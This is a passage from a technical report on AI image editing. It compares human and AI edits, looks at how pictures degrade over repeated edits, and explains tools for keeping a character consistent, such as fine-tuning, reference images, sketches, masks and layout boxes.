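The researchers also asked three AI models, GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to choose between the human and AI edits. People clearly preferred the human edits, but the AI judges split their choices roughly evenly. To measure agreement, the study uses Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

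$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two sides agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge, o1, scored 0.23. If it chose human and AI edits equally often and never called a tie, the two sides would agree by chance on 46% of the pairs, and a kappa of 0.23 would mean they actually agreed on about 58%.

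The judges agreed with people least on GPT-4o's edits, where all three had a kappa of about 0.05. OpenAI's o1 chose GPT-4o's edit 83.9% of the time, while people chose it 32.8% of the time. It is more likely that the judges missed problems that bothered people than that o1 favoured a related model, since Google's judge agreed with people no better on these edits. The judges sometimes overlooked a changed identity or described things that weren't in the picture.

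Newer AI judges do better, at least on other tasks. *VETO* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.60 between a Gemini model and the majority of five people on whether an edit had succeeded, though the kappa for a Qwen model was only 0.37. In *GoldiBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had people and AI judges decide whether edits came close enough to a target picture. GPT-6.1 agreed with people on 75% of the pairs and Claude Opus 5.5 on 72%.

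Those judges had the picture the edit was supposed to match. In another test by Yang, Li and colleagues, judges without a target picture passed 84% of correct edits, but also 55% of edits that made the requested change at half strength and 58% of those that made it at triple strength. Reddit requests also come without a target picture, so this test is closer to the forum's conditions, although its judges were open models and probably weaker.

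### Editors since early 2025

The win rates, the estimate of one third and the judges' scores are all for models from early 2025 or before. Within the study, the win rate rose from under 10% for InstructPix2Pix to nearly 40% for SeedEdit, which is about two years newer, so current models would probably get quite different results. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with a blind comparison of new AI edits and the forum's human ones.

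The nearest substitute is a test in *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). Five people rated each edit on whether it followed the instruction, left everything else alone and looked good. None of five leading AI editors, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5, passed on all three counts more than 22% of the time. The edits were chosen to be difficult, such as changing the time on a clock or the viewpoint of a building, so the low scores are not evidence of decline since 2025. The test also has no human edits for comparison and no photographs of people, the forum's most common subject. It does suggest that unrequested changes persist, since the editors were significantly better at following instructions than at keeping the rest of the picture intact.

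*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found fewer problems with unrequested changes. It tested 58 editing systems on instructions that require reasoning, and the best, a version of GPT-Image-2.5, got 56.6% right. Recent systems kept the original's appearance well and failed mostly at working out what the instruction implied. It included newer editors than Agrawal and colleagues tested, which may explain the difference. But it relied heavily on AI judges, and the Reddit study gives some reason to trust people more than AI judges on whether a picture has changed.

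An AI agent could avoid redrawing the photo by operating ordinary editing software, as a person would. The agents that Yang, Li and colleagues tested did this almost perfectly when the instructions specified every tool and setting. When the agents had to judge from a target picture how strongly to apply each tool, the best one passed 33% of the tasks. Requests on Reddit specify even less. At least 99% of those sampled from r/PhotoshopRequest and a similar forum named no tool.

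### How far the forum stands for professional work

Some of the forum's requests are small commercial jobs. The person with the logo offered $20 and wanted a file that scales to any size. Many others involve family snapshots, where one good picture is enough and the editor doesn't have to match a brand's colours or keep forty product photos consistent.

The test also simplifies how people get the edits they want. Someone who posts a request on the forum typically receives several edits and can pick the best, but the raters saw one at random, so the test understates what the forum offers. A professional's client usually gets one editor's work but can ask for revisions, and someone using an AI editor can try again. The study allowed no second round for either human or AI edits.

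Professionals may also divide the work between AI and hand editing. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), an architect with four years of editing experience preferred AI for quick edits and manual editing for final presentations. Other participants also switched between the two depending on the task. For people who work this way, an AI edit judged worse than a finished human edit may still save time as a draft if its unrequested changes are easy to find and undo.

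## Correcting one picture over several rounds

When an edit goes wrong, most people ask for another. Each new edit can also fail, and it normally starts from the previous output, including any damage already in it. After several rounds, the picture may be further from what its creator intended than it was at the start.

### Three edits in a row

*EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 editing models on 572 photographs. Each photograph came with three instructions, such as turning an aeroplane blue, removing a door or changing the number of bears to three. The models applied each edit to the result of the previous one. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 75% for following instructions after one edit, 56% after two and 40% after three.

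These figures seem to show an editor that gets worse every round, but the score counts a photograph as a success only if every edit so far has worked. If each edit has an independent 75% chance of working, the expected scores are

$$0.75, \qquad 0.75^2 \approx 0.56, \qquad 0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

The measured scores are almost the same. Seventy-two percent of the photographs that passed the first two edits also passed the third, so GPT-Image-1.5 failed at a nearly steady rate.

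For some other models, the paper also reports how often each edit worked, regardless of whether the earlier edits had worked. All figures in the table are percentages, except consistency, which is a score out of 100.

| Editor | 1st edit worked | 2nd edit worked | 3rd edit worked | All three worked | Consistency after one edit | Consistency after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.2 | not given | not given | 40.1 | 94.5 | 88.5 |
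| Seedream 4.0 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 92.5 | 85.9 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 73.1 | 38.4 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.9 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 22.6 | 84.2 | 78.0 |

Seedream 4.0 was as reliable on the third edit as on the first, but Qwen-Image-Edit got worse. At its initial success rate, Qwen-Image-Edit would have completed all three edits on 39% of photographs, but it did so on only 23%.

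Even the steady editors finished slightly below the simple prediction, probably because of how the researchers chose the instructions. A photograph's three instructions were normally of different kinds, and some kinds are much harder than others. Seedream 4.0 succeeded with at least 98% of colour changes, so someone who wanted three of them would almost always get them all, but it succeeded with only about 20% of changes in number. No photograph had two changes in number, so these failures affected more photographs. Drawing three different kinds of edit at random and multiplying Seedream's success rates for them gives an average of 41%, close to the 42% it achieved.

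The automatic grader matched human judgments on 81% of edits, while people agreed with each other on 86%. It sometimes marks a correct edit as a failure, for example by detecting a stone railing where the editor has put a wooden fence. Such mistakes compound over three edits, so the true success rates may be higher.

The consistency score tracks unrequested changes by measuring how closely the background and untouched objects still match the original photograph. GPT-Image-1.5's score fell from 94 to 91 to 88. The decline shows that small changes add up even when an editor handles each instruction about as well as before, though the scores are not percentages of the picture preserved.

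### Eight or ten edits

Damage that isn't visible after three edits can appear in longer sequences. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) ran 100 sequences of ten edits. GPT-Image-1 got the first three edits right in 82% of sequences. If it had kept succeeding at the same rate, it would have got all ten right in about 52%, but it did so in only 1%. In 69% of sequences, the picture collapsed by the end, meaning an AI judge found it visibly degraded twice in a row.

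Newer models did far better. GPT-Image-2 completed all ten edits in 96% of sequences and Nano Banana Pro in 91%, and neither collapsed once.

*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger decline in the same two models over eight edits. On a scale of 0 to 10, Nano Banana Pro's average consistency fell from 9.8 to 7.5 and GPT-Image-2's from 8.7 to 5.8. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which gives every later edit a zero once a sequence has clearly failed.

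The two tests also measure consistency differently. Zhao and colleagues compared each result with the picture just before it, so a face could change slightly every time and still pass ten checks. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared each result with the original, which is the better test for someone who needs the person in the photograph to remain recognisable.

### A hundred copies with no changes requested

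In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when no change is requested. They asked Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica of a clean picture, then for a replica of that replica, and so on for 100 steps. They did this five times with each of 12 pictures, including a skyscraper, a misty forest and a peacock feather.

The damage was easy to see after about five to ten copies. Noise built up, fine texture disappeared, and some pictures took on a green tint. One picture was a grid of cartoon portraits with red, orange, purple and blue in the eyes. Within five copies, only red and blue were left.

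Rewording the prompt, changing the seed, and asking the model to remove noise all failed to prevent the damage. In a related test that added objects to a table, keeping the whole sequence in one chat didn't help either, even though the model still had access to the earlier clean pictures.

The model also became worse at following simple instructions. In one sequence, the researchers asked for one more apple at each step. When there were seven apples, the model's reasoning summary listed the new total as eight for three steps in a row, but the image still showed seven. At the next step, the model added a whole row. New objects sometimes looked clean against an increasingly noisy background, presumably because the model had drawn them from scratch.

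Tang and colleagues found similar damage with Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen-Image-Edit, although each left different marks. The invisible watermark that Google puts in Nano Banana 2's pictures might explain the noise in those copies, but it wouldn't explain the damage from the other two models, which come from different companies.

### Why quality scores missed the damage

The researchers scored the copies with 23 measures that assess the quality of a single image without comparing it to the original. On 21 of them, some later copies scored better than the first. On BRISQUE, a widely used measure where lower is better, one picture's score improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies, even though the picture was by then full of noise.

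Some of the 21 measures were right much of the time, but a measure failed the test if it got even one of the 12 pictures wrong. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers trained these measures mainly on distortions that look different from the noise that generators add. A measure that isn't given the original for comparison also can't detect that a smooth surface has become grainy, and may count the grain as detail.

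The two measures that passed, VisualQuality-R1 and RALI, use large vision-language models. The researchers think VisualQuality-R1 may have benefited from more varied training data. Neither measure is perfect, and RALI's scores fluctuated when the picture's contents changed.

Judging a picture with a general vision-language model isn't a safe substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show a series of edits by Qwen-Image-Edit with increasingly obvious bright streaks, and such a model rated them all favourably. This may be one reason Zhao and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, found no collapses with Nano Banana Pro over ten edits. Another may be that real edits redraw parts of the picture, unlike copying, which preserves every flaw.

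Chen, Wang and colleagues used the two measures that had passed. Over eight real edits, the average quality of Nano Banana Pro's pictures fell only from 4.17 to 4.05 out of 5, and GPT-Image-2's from 4.22 to 4.17. Seedream 5.0 Lite's fell further, from 4.27 to 3.75. The copying experiment therefore probably overstates how much pictures degrade in ordinary editing with the best models. *ACEdit* (2026), which proposes a training method for repeated editing, also notes that a long series of edits doesn't always degrade the picture.

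### How small errors grow

Some of the damage comes from the compression that most generators rely on. The damage is hard to see after one compression, but every round of editing compresses the picture again. *REED-VAE* (2025) isolates this effect by repeatedly encoding and decoding a picture without editing it or running the generator. Significant flaws appear after five to ten rounds of this.

Training adds to the problem. If $I^{(0)}$ is the original picture, $e_k$ the instruction in round $k$ and $G$ the editor, repeated editing is

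$$I^{(k)} = G\left(I^{(k-1)}, e_k\right)$$

Developers usually train the editor $G$ on clean pictures. From the second round on, its input is its own output, which contains small errors of a kind absent from its training pictures. $G$ may reproduce a faint speckle as if it were part of the scene, making it slightly stronger in the next picture.

Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by training image-editing models on such errors. They had a model copy a picture several times, then trained it to edit the damaged copy as a reference version of the same model would edit the clean original. Whenever the model in training had improved enough, it became the new reference. After this training, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 completed 44% of ten-edit sequences, up from 3%. The gain supports their explanation, although more than half of the sequences still failed.

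### More attempts or different tools

A person who gets a bad edit can also try the same editor again or switch to another tool. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. Most of the researchers work at Adobe, which sells editing software. They assembled 600 requests to edit photographs, 20 for each of 30 kinds of edit, and collected two to four results for each request. Five professional Photoshop retouchers, who couldn't see which method had made each result, together marked every result that completed the request acceptably.

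The general editor, which can attempt any instruction, produced no usable result for 256 requests (42.7%). At least one specialised tool succeeded on 175 of those. These tools included an object remover, exact flips and rotations, formulas for adjusting brightness and colour, and masks that protect pixels outside the edited area. No tool worked for the remaining 81.

The general editor was FLUX.2-klein-9B, a small open-weight model. In the test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, it averaged 6.1 out of 10 for following instructions at the eighth edit, compared with 8.8 for Nano Banana Pro. The retouchers didn't assess the best editors, which would probably have failed on fewer of the 600 requests.

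The failure rate also depends on the mix of requests. The editor gave a usable result for all 20 requests for line art, all 20 for an artistic style and 15 of the 20 for removing an object. It managed none of the 20 rotations, one of the 20 horizontal flips and two of the 20 requests to sharpen a picture. Ordinary software can flip a photograph perfectly by reversing the order of the pixels in each row. The earlier comparison with human editors found the same weakness at cropping, which also requires no new content.

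Generating more samples with the general editor did little to help. When an AI judge picked one result for each request from a group that included the specialised tools' results, its choice was usable for 68.2% of requests, compared with 45.2% when it picked from a larger group made only by the general editor.

Simple probability suggests why. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

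$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, four attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts therefore help when an edit fails because of an unlucky seed. They make no difference when the editor can't do the edit at all, such as a rotation it never gets right, because $p$ is then zero.

Xu and colleagues found the same thing when they built the tools into an automatic system, also called EditAgent, and ran it on the three-edit test from *EdiVal-Agent*. With Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 as the general editor, the system scored 49.4 overall after the third edit without extra samples or specialised tools. Taking two, four or eight samples each time gave scores of 47.5, 48.9 and 49.0. Using the specialised tools instead gave 53.2.

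The system also has to recognise a good result. The researchers tested a judge on 515 of the requests. Picking at random would have found a usable result 59.3% of the time. The judge found one 71.6% of the time when it scored results one by one and 73.6% when it compared them side by side. With close-ups, a map of the changed pixels and measurements such as brightness, it found one 81.3% of the time. People can make similar checks by zooming in and switching between the original and the edit.

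The complete system took roughly ten times as long to run as the general editor alone, but it raised the share of photographs on which FLUX.2-klein-9B completed all three edits from 31.8% to 40.2%, about the same as GPT-Image-1.5.

### Starting again from the original

Xu and colleagues also tested whether repairing a flawed edit works better than starting again. They took 144 requests, a third of them for a single edit and the rest for four or eight edits at once. Both methods used FLUX.2-klein-9B and could make up to four pictures.

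In successive refinement, an AI model looked at the latest picture, wrote a correction and applied it to that picture. It did this three times, then chose the best of the four pictures. In the other method, the system made two separate attempts from the original photograph. If the AI model accepted neither, it revised the instruction and made two more attempts from the original.

The retouchers compared the final pictures without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the fresh attempts in 102 cases and successive refinement in 28, with 14 ties. Fresh attempts won 78.5% of the comparisons that had a winner. Refinement lost even though the system could have gone back to its first picture whenever the corrections made things worse.

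The result may not hold to the same degree for everyone. An AI model wrote the corrections, and a person who can see exactly what is wrong might write better ones. A stronger editor would also do less damage in each round. Xu and colleagues note that refining a picture over several rounds has worked well for generating new ones, where there is no original photograph to preserve.

Still, it is better to save every good version and, when an edit fails, return to the last good one and reword the instruction. Asking the editor to repair the failed picture keeps whatever damage the failed edit caused. If each edit works 75% of the time, and the person checks every result and retries once after a failure, the chance of getting an edit right rises to $1 - 0.25^2$, or about 94%, and the chance of getting three in a row rises from 42% to 82%. These figures are the best case because they assume the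 second try is independent of the first, whereas an editor that has just drawn the wrong number of bears is quite likely to do so again.

Someone who goes back to the original after several edits have succeeded has to request them all again at once, and some editors do worse that way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that Nano Banana completed all three edits on 35% of photographs when it made them one at a time, but on 28% when one prompt asked for all of them. Qwen-Image-Edit, which performs poorly when editing its own output, did better with the single prompt (28%) than with separate edits (23%). With a good editor, making the edits separately and going back only one step after a failure is therefore usually better. Ordinary software is better for crops, rotations and brightness changes because it doesn't redraw the picture.

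## Keeping one character the same: fine-tuning, sketches, masks and boxes

Several tools let people guide image generators with pictures, sketches and coordinates as well as words, which gives the generators some of the reliability of ordinary editing software. Each tool controls one aspect of the picture, so a job with several requirements usually needs more than one.

Suppose a swimming school has a mascot, an otter with a yellow scarf and a notch in its left ear. A designer has to make a poster with the otter in the lower right, standing beside a pool with one arm raised. Just before printing, the school asks for a beach instead of the pool, but the otter's face, pose and position have to stay the same.

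Even if the prompt includes the scarf and the notch, the generator will draw a somewhat different otter each time. Generators also often get positions wrong when given only text.

### Training the generator on the mascot

The designer can fine-tune the generator on pictures of the otter. The usual method comes from *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which needs only three to five pictures of a subject. The designer captions each picture "a [V] otter", where [V] is a rare string of letters with almost no meaning in the model before training. Training links the string to this particular otter, and the designer can then write "a [V] otter waving on a beach".

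If the model trained on nothing else, it might start putting a yellow scarf on every otter. DreamBooth counters this by mixing in pictures of ordinary otters that the model made before the training. In the notation of the first section, where the network learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from picture to noise, the training error is

$$L = \lVert v_\theta(x_t, c) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert v_\theta(x'_t, c') - (x'_1 - x'_0)\rVert^2$$

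Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $c$ is the caption "a [V] otter". Primed symbols refer to the ordinary otters, captioned "an otter", and $\lambda$ sets how much these otters count.

The main danger is overfitting. If all five pictures show the otter facing forward beside a pool, the network can reduce its error by memorising the tiles and the stance along with the face. The prompt about a beach may then produce pool tiles, and the arm may stay down. Ruiz and colleagues list this among their method's failures and also found that a subject's colours sometimes changed with the background. Stopping the training earlier helps, but stopping too early produces a generic otter in a scarf. It is sensible to save several versions during training and try each on scenes unlike the training pictures.

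Varied training pictures help more, but they take work to collect, especially when the character is invented and can't be photographed like a real dog. If a mascot exists in only one drawing, the designer has to draw or generate the other views and check the left ear in each, because the model will learn any mistake that gets through.

DreamBooth originally adjusted the whole image network, which takes a lot of memory and produces a file as large as the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised for language models, is much cheaper. It leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a small correction:

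$$W = W_0 + BA$$

FLUX.1-dev's attention layers use matrices with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 3,072 columns, and $B$ has 3,072 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 98,304 numbers, while the full matrix holds about 9.4 million. $A$ reduces the matrix's input to 16 numbers, and $B$ turns those into a correction to the matrix's output. If the designer adapts 200 matrices of this size and stores each number in two bytes, the file is about 40 megabytes instead of 3.8 gigabytes.

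LoRA combines easily with DreamBooth because DreamBooth determines the captions and training pictures, while LoRA determines which weights change. A low rank also gives the model less capacity to memorise the training pictures, though memorising is still possible.

A LoRA works only with the base model it was trained on, or a close relative. If a new model's matrices have a different size, $BA$ can't be added to them. If they have the same size but different contents, the 16 measurements may pick up something unrelated to otters. Moving to a better model therefore means training again, so the designer should keep the training pictures and captions.

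Companies can buy fine-tuning as a service. Adobe sells it as Firefly Custom Models, which train on a company's own pictures. Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX models, lets customers generate pictures with their own fine-tunes of FLUX 1.1 and FLUX.1 Fill. Black Forest Labs now recommends the newer FLUX.2 [pro] for most work, so a company that trained its mascot on FLUX 1.1 must choose between staying on the old model and starting over with a new one.

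According to Forrester's *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work*, the design platform Canva says its "brand intelligence" automatically applies a company's standards, visual identity and style to new and existing work. That should work better for keeping colours and typefaces consistent than for keeping an otter's face the same. Forrester advises companies to measure how much rework they do before and after adopting such tools, and warns that they still need confidence that a targeted edit won't cause problems elsewhere.

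### Showing the generator a reference picture

Many current models can keep a character the same without further training. The designer attaches a picture of the otter to the prompt and asks for the same otter on a beach. *FLUX.1 Kontext*, released in 2025, was built for this kind of task, which *More Consistent Characters and Styles* describes as "Same character, new background, new action."

Kontext encodes the reference picture into the same kind of compressed grid as the picture it is making, then processes both together. In the attention formula from the first section, $K$ and $V$ have entries for each position in the reference as well as for each word. A position where the new ear is forming can therefore take information directly from the ear in the reference, including its notch. Fine-tuning stores the otter's appearance in the model's weights, while Kontext needs the reference each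 time it makes a picture.

This takes little work, since the designer needs only one good picture and can change the mascot's scarf next year by attaching a different picture. But a front view doesn't show the otter's back or tail, so the model has to generate them without a reference, perhaps differently each time. More reference images can show the missing parts. Runware, a company that resells access to image models, says FLUX 3 Image accepts up to ten at once. The designer could supply pictures of the otter from several sides, a photograph of the beach and an earlier poster for the style.

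Attaching the original drawing every time is better than attaching the latest result, because otherwise small changes to the face accumulate from picture to picture, as they do in repeated editing. For a single poster, references are the obvious first choice because a failed attempt wastes a minute rather than a training run. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a long series, or when pictures made from references keep losing a small detail like the notch.

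### Fixing the pose with a sketch

A reference shows what the otter looks like, but not where the raised arm should go. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets the designer supply a separate picture to show this. The picture can be a sketch, the outlines of a photograph, a map of distances from the camera, or a stick figure that marks the joints.

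ControlNet freezes the original generator and adds a trainable copy of the part of the network that encodes the noisy picture. The copy also receives the sketch, and its output goes back into the frozen network. For one block of the network, this is

$$y = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\!\left(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\right)$$

The frozen block, with weights $\Theta$, processes the input $x$ as before. The copy, with weights $\Theta_c$, processes $x$ together with the sketch $c$. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero.

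Because of these zeros, the copy contributes nothing at first and the generator makes the same pictures as before. Without them, an untrained connection would feed random values into a working network and might damage what it had learned. A layer of zeros can still learn, because the change to a weight depends on its input and on the error, and both can be nonzero. If the input is 2, the error gradient at the output is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight moves from 0 to −0.01 after one step. LoRA also starts $B$ at zero, but it starts $A$ at random values because neither would ever change if both started at zero.

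The ControlNet's developer does this training once for each type of input, using many pictures paired with their outlines or stick figures. The designer only has to provide the sketch, and a rough one is often enough. A designer who can't draw can photograph a colleague waving and use software to extract the outline.

An outline taken from a person keeps the person's proportions, so it could give the school's otter human legs. A stick figure gives the model more freedom over the body, but software for finding joints is mostly designed for human bodies. For a mascot, a simple sketch in the right proportions is probably the safest choice. It also fixes the otter's position on the canvas, but the face still has to come from a reference or a fine-tune. Following a bad sketch closely makes the picture bad too, so most software lets the user reduce the sketch's influence.

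Newer models need fewer of these extra tools. Since its September 2025 version, Qwen-Image-Edit has accepted outlines, depth maps and stick figures as input images without needing a separate ControlNet. The designer still supplies much the same material but no longer has to find an add-on that matches the base model.

### Giving the otter a place on the poster

If only the position matters, a box is quicker to draw than a sketch. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* advertises a model that lets users lay out a picture with bounding boxes, one for each element. According to Runware, the user adds a table to the prompt, giving each element a name and a box with coordinates from 0 to 1,000.

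The designer might give the otter a box from 620 to 900 across and from 350 to 950 down, leaving the top of the poster for the title. On a picture 3,840 pixels wide, the otter would stand between about pixels 2,381 and 3,456. The box makes "lower right" exact, but it doesn't control which arm is up or which way the otter faces. The designer also has to plan the whole layout before seeing any of it.

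The company also says users can edit a finished picture one box at a time, and that "Everything you didn't touch stays exactly where it was." That would be strictly true if the software pasted the old pixels back outside the box, but at best approximately true if the network redraws the whole picture. A customer can check by subtracting the original picture from the edited one, since any difference outside the box is an unrequested change.

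No independent test of FLUX 3 Image's boxes seems to exist yet. Yue and Vance succeeded with a faint grid in the starting noise, which gives the general idea some support. But their grid changed the noise directly, whereas FLUX 3 Image receives its boxes as text, so it has to learn what the numbers mean.

Canva has moved the layout work to the model. In October 2026, it released Craft, its first publicly available image model, which it trained on templates designed by people (Hale, *Canva launches Craft*, 2026). Canva says Craft plans how the elements relate to each other and where the text goes before it draws the picture (EconoTimes, *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering*, 2026).

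A plan of this kind could well keep the title off the otter's face, and templates seem like good material for learning where titles belong. The designer has to do very little. However, the plan is still a guess at a good layout, and it can't reflect a preference for the lower right that the designer never mentioned. A model trained on popular templates may also favour the arrangements they share. These possibilities still need testing, since Canva's description is the only evidence so far.

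### Replacing the pool with a beach

When the school changes its mind, the designer wants to keep the otter exactly as it is and redraw everything else. A mask does this. It is a second picture of the same size that marks which pixels may change. Software combines the old picture $C_t$ with the newly generated one $\hat{C}$ by

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \odot (1-M) + \hat{C} \odot M$$

where $M$ is 1 where the new picture should appear and 0 where the old one should stay, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. At the edge, many programs use values in between to soften the join. If the old pixel has a brightness of 200, the new one 80, and $M$ is 0.25, the result is 150 + 20 = 170.

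*Step-by-step Layered Design Generation* (Khan, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form, but ordinary photo editors have long combined pictures the same way. The formula copies the protected pixels straight from the old picture, without putting them through the generator's compression again, so the otter can't slowly degrade however many backgrounds the school tries.

Designers used to draw a mask by tracing around the fur by hand. Now they can usually click on the otter, and a segmentation model, which finds the outlines of objects, traces it for them. Khan and colleagues automate the click too. Their language model predicts a rough box around the area to change, and a segmentation model proposes several outlines. The program keeps the outline that best matches the box, measured by the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. An outline of 800 pixels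 entirely inside a box of 1,000 would score 0.8. The program then widens the mask slightly so that its edge doesn't cut into the object.

To fill the masked area, the designer can use a model made for this, such as FLUX.1 Fill. It takes both the picture and the mask as inputs, so the new sand should look plausible where it meets the otter's feet. Black Forest Labs offers related tools for erasing a marked object and for extending a picture beyond its edges. The US Copyright Office has registered a picture that a person made through many masked edits, as a later section explains.

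But a mask can preserve too much. The otter still has the pool's bluish light on its fur, and its shadow was removed along with the tiles, so it may look pasted onto a sunny beach. The designer can relight the otter, which means changing the pixels the mask was supposed to protect, or ask for a beach whose light matches the otter's. A tattoo artist interviewed for *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* wanted a tool that could find the light source in a picture and match the light and shadows to it.

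Layers make late changes even easier. In a layered file, the otter, the title and the background are separate, so the designer can replace the background without cutting anything out. Khan and colleagues built a system called SLEDGE that adds one layer for each instruction. It uses a mask to put pictures into a design, as above. For text, the model predicts the wording, typeface, size, colour and position, and ordinary software draws the letters. The designer can therefore correct a title by typing, instead of relying on an image generator to spell it correctly.

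The training material came from more than 23,000 finished designs whose separate elements were available. For each design, GPT-4o worked out an order in which someone could have assembled it and wrote an instruction for every step, which produced about 183,000 training examples. Khan and colleagues report that SLEDGE preserved designs better than editing models they adapted to the task, but the comparison used their own benchmark and relied mainly on AI judges. The check on the benchmark's instructions was also weak, because GPT-4o both wrote them and reviewed them, approving 99.7%.

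Canva makes a similar promise commercially. It released Canva AI 2.0 as a research preview in April 2026, and the tool produces "layered, editable output from a single prompt", according to Gilbane's *Canva introduces Canva AI 2.0* (2026). How useful the layers are depends on where the model separates them. If the otter stands behind a beach ball, its layer may have a hole where the ball was, and moving the ball would mean generating the missing fur.

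The safest approach for the swimming school's poster would have been to plan for the change of background from the start. The designer could have used references and a sketch to make the otter once, on a transparent layer and in fairly neutral light, then generated the background separately. The pool version would have taken a little longer, but the beach version would have needed only a new background, a shadow and some colour adjustments.

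### Letting AI propose the controls

With all these tools, the designer has to know which one to use and how. Three small studies from 2026 tested systems that do part of this work by turning the user's rough idea into something they can inspect and change.

Atelier, the editor in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, would be useful for matching the otter to its beach. The user types a wish such as "make the leaves pop", and a language model produces one to six ordinary controls, already set to suggested values. For example, moving a slider called "Leaf contrast" from 100 to 128 raised the underlying contrast setting from 20 to 49, brightened the whites and darkened the blacks. The user can adjust each of these settings separately or limit the change to one object. Because the program applies ordinary adjustments to existing pixels,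 it can't redraw a face.

Twelve people with intermediate or professional editing experience each edited two photographs, one with the proposed controls and one without. Both versions included masks, generative fill and the full set of manual controls, so the test isolated the effect of the proposals. Afterwards, participants compared the two versions:

| Question | Proposed controls | Manual controls | No difference |
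|---|---|---|---|
| Which did you prefer overall? | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Which helped you explore ideas? | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Which took less mental effort? | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Which gave you more control? | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| With which was the result more your own work? | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Participants took about as long with the proposals (16.6 minutes) as without them (16.8), though a 20-minute limit may have hidden a difference. With the proposals, they made more adjustments of their own, 26 a minute compared with 11. On average, they accepted about a third of the proposals unchanged.

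Oddly, people who adjusted so much felt less in control. Their ratings of control in a separate questionnaire were also lower with the proposals, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) and, with so many measures and so few people, could be chance. One explanation from the interviews is that participants could change a proposed value but often couldn't tell why the system had proposed it. The proposals also influenced what they wanted. One participant admitted getting hooked on them and said, "I used my brain a little less". Another wanted a green boat and couldn't get one, although the system had found the right object.

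Hegemann and colleagues tried a different kind of control with ToMigo, which shows the user how it has interpreted a request before drawing anything. It builds a concept graph from a short brief and some reference pictures. The points of the graph are design decisions, such as a playful mood or bright colours, and the links show how one decision supports another. The user can edit or delete a decision, or lock it so the system doesn't change it.

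In the first study, people described their design ideas and then rated two pictures for each idea from 1 to 5, one made with the graph and one without. Across 280 ideas, the average ratings were 3.98 with the graph and 4.02 without. The researchers tested the difference and found the ratings equivalent to within 0.15 of a point. Writing down an interpretation therefore made no meaningful difference to the ratings when users had no chance to correct it.

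Before seeing any pictures, participants also listed the features they wanted. Of these, 49% were explicit in their briefs and 35% were implied. The other 16% were only weakly implied, were unrelated to the brief or contradicted it. Hegemann and colleagues take this as a sign that intentions change during the process. The briefs could equally have been underspecified, and some of the features may have been visible in the reference pictures.

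The second study let people edit the graph. The 31 participants used either ToMigo or a chat system for up to 15 minutes. ToMigo users agreed more strongly that the system helped them work out how to make the best possible design (3.88 compared with 3.07, p = 0.01). Of the eight statements in the questionnaire, only those about working out how to proceed showed significant differences. If the eight comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 8% of the time. In interviews, users liked being able to lock the colours and move on to other details, which would presumably also help someone who wants to keep a finished mascot the same. One person in the chat group avoided the button for a new picture for fear that it would change everything. But two ToMigo users found the number of decisions on the screen overwhelming.

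Professional designers benefited less from a similar approach in a test reported in *Brief2Design* (Kikuchi and Ogawa, 2026). The system extracts the requirements from a client's brief and suggests missing ones. It then offers separate options for objects, backgrounds, text, lettering and composition, and combines the chosen options into a picture. Twelve designers at the company where the researchers work used both this system and a chat system. In each task, they had 15 minutes to produce two different proposals for a client.

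The designers submitted both proposals in 17 of 24 tasks with Brief2Design and in 22 of 24 with chat. A confusing submission form may explain some of the gap, since it led one participant to submit nothing. In some comparisons, the prompts were more varied with Brief2Design, but the images were not, as measured by DreamSim. Kikuchi and Ogawa point out that such a measure may miss differences in layout, which matter a lot in graphic design.

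The designers gave requirement extraction their highest rating, 4.2 out of 5, but rated composition suggestions only 3.2. Each picture took them about three minutes or more with Brief2Design and two to three minutes with chat. Generating the final picture alone took 60 to 90 seconds, and one designer said they spent more time waiting than working. The same workflow might therefore do noticeably better with a faster generator.

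## An experiment with 219 illustrators: time spent and quality reached

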